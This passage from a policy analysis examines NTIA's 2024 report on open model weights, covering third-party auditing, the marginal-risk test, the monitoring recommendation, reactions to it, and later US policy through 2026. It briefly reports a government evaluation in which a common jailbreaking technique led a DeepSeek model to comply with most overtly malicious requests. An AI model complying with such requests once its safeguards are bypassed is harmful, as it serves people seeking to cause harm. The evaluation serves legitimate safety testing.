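*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* objected to broad restrictions on weights, such as export controls, which it said could hamper safety testing that relies on open models. It conceded that openness is not always beneficial, and did not argue against private audits. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group also defended wide availability, but accepted control of access where safety and security make it necessary. The disagreement is narrower than the comments make it look. It concerns models that might do serious harm if published, and whether outsiders can trust the private audits that would replace publication.

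### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had replaced the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Because the weights were public, CAISI could run the models on its own servers without DeepSeek's cooperation. Its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

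A Chinese company might well have refused an audit by the US government, so this case supports the claim that auditors don't need permission when weights are public. It provides little evidence about whether public weights allow deeper audits, because the jailbreaking test measured outputs. The audit was done by CAISI, which has staff and computers that most outsiders lack, rather than by a crowd of volunteers. Its findings could not change the copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

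In the same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI, working with the company through private access, had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, which it could do because it ran the product itself. But the public learned of the findings from OpenAI, which had agreed to the testing and could decide how much of it to describe.

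Researchers have since proposed ways to make access to closed models less dependent on the developer's goodwill. Shayne Longpre, who had signed the Stanford HAI comment, co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which argues that outsiders who find flaws in AI systems need better ways to report them. The paper recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw affects. With these measures, researchers the developer did not choose could test a closed model with less legal risk, but they would still see only what its public product shows.

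Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public transparency cannot be enough, because many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They proposed giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information and defined four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. The top level addresses the fear that developers will narrow or manipulate private audits, but it remains a proposal, and a developer that expects to fail such an audit will probably not volunteer for it.

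## What NTIA concluded about auditing and why it recommended monitoring

In its July 2024 report, NTIA agreed with the commenters who said auditors need a model's weights, and it counted easier auditing among the benefits of publishing them. In its passage on auditing, it did not compare publishing weights with giving auditors private access to them. NTIA advised against restricting open weights mainly because evidence about their risks was lacking. It wanted audits, mostly of closed models, to supply some of that evidence.

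### The passage on auditing

Under the heading "Auditing and Accountability", NTIA called weights, along with data and source code, "a critical piece of any accountability regime". It wrote that public weights make it easier for neutral third parties to assess a system and check the developer's own safety tests. It judged access to the weights alone "insufficient" for more exhaustive testing but "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models".

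NTIA expected outside audits to help in three ways. A developer can use the findings to improve its next model, and other developers can avoid the same weaknesses. Audits also hold developers accountable for their internal safety checks and businesses accountable for the models they choose to use. Finally, people who learn from audits what a model can do may trust it more where trust is deserved, and can prepare for demonstrated harms.

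Most of these benefits depend on publishing the findings. A developer can improve its model after a confidential audit, but its competitors and the public learn nothing unless somebody releases the results. The developer could let the auditor publish everything except the weights.

NTIA added that a system of third-party evaluation may be hard to set up because evaluations differ from one another, no one can yet fully describe how models fail, and the potential risks are large. Publishing weights might bring in more people to look for unknown failures, but it would not make their tests comparable or give auditors a way to know when they have tested enough.

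The endnotes do little to support the passage. For the statement that weights are necessary, NTIA cited its own *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024, which describes independent audits as "central to any accountability structure". That supports having audits, but doesn't address what auditors need to see. NTIA cited only one public comment in the passage, Barrett's remark about removable safeguards, for the claim that accessible weights help regulators and independent researchers oversee AI. The remark describes a risk of publishing weights, so the note may be in the wrong place.

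NTIA cited the comments that do support the passage in the notes to other pages. It grouped the benefits of open weights under headings such as public safety, society and research, and auditing is relevant to all of them. CDT's comparison of black-box and white-box audits and IBM's warning about evaluations without "deep access" are in a note on research and development. The comments on finding bias are in the notes to a passage on discrimination.

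In that passage, NTIA wrote that civil rights groups have long worked together to test for discrimination, and that public weights let them keep doing so. Its example was the Justice Department's Fair Housing Testing Program, which began in 1991. Testers in such programmes typically pose as people looking for a home and compare how a landlord treats applicants of different races. They don't see how the landlord reaches a decision, so this is a black-box test, like the paired CVs in the invented audit above. The example therefore supports independent testing, but it doesn't show that testers need the weights.

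### Whether weights are "necessary"

In a note on page 32, in a discussion of research and development, NTIA conceded that there may be ways to achieve "similar benefits" without making weights widely available, which weakens its claim about auditing. As examples, it quoted RAND on structured access and Barrett on protected access for independent researchers.

The concession is consistent with the word "necessary" if private access includes the weights, because auditors would then need the weights even though the public would not. But RAND had also told NTIA that the most common approach to structured access is a flexible API, and APIs usually withhold the weights. If such an API brings similar benefits, auditors can do much of their work without the weights, and "necessary" is too strong. NTIA did not say which kind of access it meant.

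Under either reading, the note does not address whether auditors need the developer's permission. It is about research, and a researcher studying how models work can often choose another model if one developer refuses, but an auditor checking a particular company's claims cannot. NTIA would have had a stronger case if it had called weights necessary for some valuable tests.

### The marginal-risk test

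NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It therefore set three conditions that a benefit or risk must meet to count as marginal. It did not apply them one by one to auditing, but auditing can illustrate how they work.

The benefit must differ in size between dual-use foundation models with public weights and those without. Auditing clearly meets this condition if the closed model is available only through an API, but less clearly if its developer already gives chosen auditors access to the weights.

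The benefit must also exceed what other technologies and smaller AI models provide. An audit of a particular large model would count, because nobody can do it on a small one, but a technique that researchers can develop just as well on a small open model would not.

Finally, future models must provide a benefit beyond that of models already released. Researchers who need a large model to experiment on can already download Llama 2 70B, so another release helps them less than it helps people who want to audit the new model itself. Auditing particular models therefore meets this test better than general safety research does, although NTIA listed both as benefits.

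NTIA said explicitly that the test does not excuse a dangerous release merely because equally dangerous systems exist, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. It also admitted that the test is hard to apply. Most research is on models already released, and it shows relatively little about what the next one will add. Evidence that would justify a restriction might therefore appear only after a model with the dangerous ability exists, and possibly after its weights are public.

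### Three options and the evidence for them

NTIA compared three policies. The last column of the table below draws out what each would mean for audits.

| Policy | Main arguments for | Main arguments against | Consequence for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the availability of weights | Makes it harder for malicious users and rival states to adapt powerful models | Slows research, may drive investment abroad, and fails if other countries publish similar models | Fewer outsiders can examine the models |
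| Monitor models and prepare to respond | Gives the government time to build expertise and target specific risks | Costs the government money and burdens companies, especially small ones | Auditors' findings become part of the government's evidence |
| Accept or promote openness | Imposes the least regulation and gives researchers more models to study | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce the risks | More models are open to inspection, but nobody has to inspect them |

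The comments in the endnotes give the most detail on the drawbacks of restricting model weights. The National Association of Manufacturers told NTIA that public weights allow independent examination of whether a model is fit for its purpose. EleutherAI wrote that public weights allow a wider range of people to become "auditors of safety". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more cautious, saying that more research was needed on how different degrees of access affect people's ability to scrutinise a model, and that the documentation of open models varies greatly in detail.

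Some restrictions might also violate the First Amendment. CDT, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that it may protect the publication of weights as speech. NTIA also cited an article by Alan Rozenshtein that argues there is no general First Amendment right to publish weights, and did not choose between the two views.

The evidence for restriction was thin too. NTIA wrote that limiting access to models trained on biological data might make it harder to develop biological weapons. In a note to that sentence, it quoted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying it knew of no published evaluation of how much specialised biological design tools would help. That gap in the research does not show whether the danger is large or small.

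NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring, and mostly cited comments on this option by page number without quoting them. Of the comments it did quote, the closest to this position also came from the Johns Hopkins center, which did not want export controls on open models yet. The center did think the risks of models with biological capabilities were grave enough for the government to prepare such controls in advance.

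In *Recommendations*, the web version of its advice, NTIA also argued against prohibition because it would limit "crucial evidence-gathering" by researchers, regulators, civil society and industry. But if people learn about the risks of open weights by studying published models, some of the evidence will arrive too late to withdraw the model it concerns. NTIA's answer was to study closed models first.

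### Audits of closed models as an early warning

NTIA advised the government to take three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set for each risk, and act if the evidence warrants it. Audits belong mainly to the first step. NTIA wanted the government to standardise testing and auditing methods, and to encourage audits of certain closed models by independent auditors or by the government itself. It said the government should require these audits where appropriate and where it had the legal authority.

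The models that mattered most were closed ones with greater abilities than the best open models. NTIA called these a "leading indicator", because open models had tended to acquire the same abilities later. Auditors who find a dangerous ability in a closed model can therefore warn the government before anyone publishes weights with that ability. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, to test leading models before and after deployment. It also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models.

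The warning's usefulness depends on the delay between closed models and comparable open ones, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Stability AI, a developer of open models, told the agency that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2, but that Llama 2 70B had rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI said the delay depended largely on funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw.

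Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit takes three months, the government takes four more to decide on a restriction, and the restriction takes another three to come into force. If open models are 18 months behind closed ones, the government has eight months to spare, but if they are only eight months behind, the restriction takes effect two months too late. Testing a closed model before its release or preparing the restriction in advance would gain some time.

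Auditing one company's closed model also helps predict some properties of later open models better than others. Two developers may both produce models that can find flaws in software, because both want their models to be good at programming. But they may use different training data and safeguards, so one model's biases may not appear in the other. NTIA partly addressed this problem by recommending criteria for deciding which dual-use models should be tested before their weights become widely available, with results made public as far as possible.

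The passage on accountability treated an audit as a check on a developer and its model, but here the purpose is to forecast what other developers will be able to release. Forecasting may need less access, since testers can learn much about a model's abilities from its outputs, although fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary use does not. NTIA recommended "access" for auditors of closed models without specifying what kind. If most useful testing really does require weights, the report should have recommended private white-box access for those auditors.

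The report's appendix uses a hypothetical example to show how test results might lead to action. The risk in the example is that AI enables more people to make a weapon. Evaluators would test open and closed models to estimate how much expertise a person still needs, and find out how hard the materials are to obtain. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials that carry no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the same person needed heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. NTIA did not propose actual thresholds.

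NTIA said the government should consider intervening only if the marginal risks of open weights "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It also admitted that the government did not then have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The policy therefore depended on building this capacity before open models became much more dangerous.

### Responses to the report

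The call for compulsory audits received little attention, partly because NTIA did not publicize it. The fact sheet accompanying the report (NTIA, 2024) listed research, support for outside researchers and risk indicators as ways of collecting evidence, but not audits. The press release (NTIA, 2024) quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on "embracing openness" and did not mention audits either. Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) did mention that NTIA had earlier called for independent audits of high-risk AI.

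Two groups that support open models were pleased with NTIA's report, though neither group's statement mentions audits. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) quotes Prem Trivedi, a co-author of the group's comment to NTIA, who welcomed the focus on marginal risk and the call for empirical evidence. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, was "particularly encouraged" by the decision not to restrict weights.

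In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Cody Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the ACLU, argued that NTIA's advice was more than "wait and see" because it required investment in people and institutions that could assess harms. He considered openness useful for auditing AI used in employment, housing and credit, and listed testing and auditing requirements among the alternatives to a general ban on publishing weights. He also wrote that open models should not get "a free pass".

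All three organisations had submitted comments in favour of openness, so their approval was predictable and does not show how the commenters who wanted restrictions judged the outcome. For those commenters, the obvious weakness was that proof of danger might come too late, as NTIA had conceded. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, presented the report as a correction to earlier fears. *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) reports him saying that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the report took a more balanced view.

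### What became of the advice

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed one of the sources of evidence NTIA had relied on, because section 4.2(a) of the order had provided for developers of certain dual-use models to give the government information that included their red-teaming results. The revocation did not cancel any NTIA rule, since the report contained only recommendations.

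The new administration kept the advice on open weights. Its July 2025 policy document, *America's AI Action Plan*, encouraged developers to publish weights but left the decision to them, which was closer to the option of promoting openness than to the monitoring NTIA had chosen. The plan also noted that academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Support for open models had crossed party lines before the election. O'Brien noted in 2024 that JD Vance, later Trump's vice president, had spoken strongly in their favour.

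The government continued to test models, but for a narrower purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate abilities that might threaten national security. The Action Plan gave CAISI a similar role and asked it to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek tests described in the previous section. These evaluations serve some of the purposes NTIA had in mind for audits of advanced models, but the plan did not propose mandatory independent audits.

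A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare* describes the result as a licensing system in practice. NTIA had mentioned export law as a possible way to restrict open weights, but the government used it on closed models. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Early access lets the government test models before public release, as NTIA wanted, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of the tests without knowing their terms and results.
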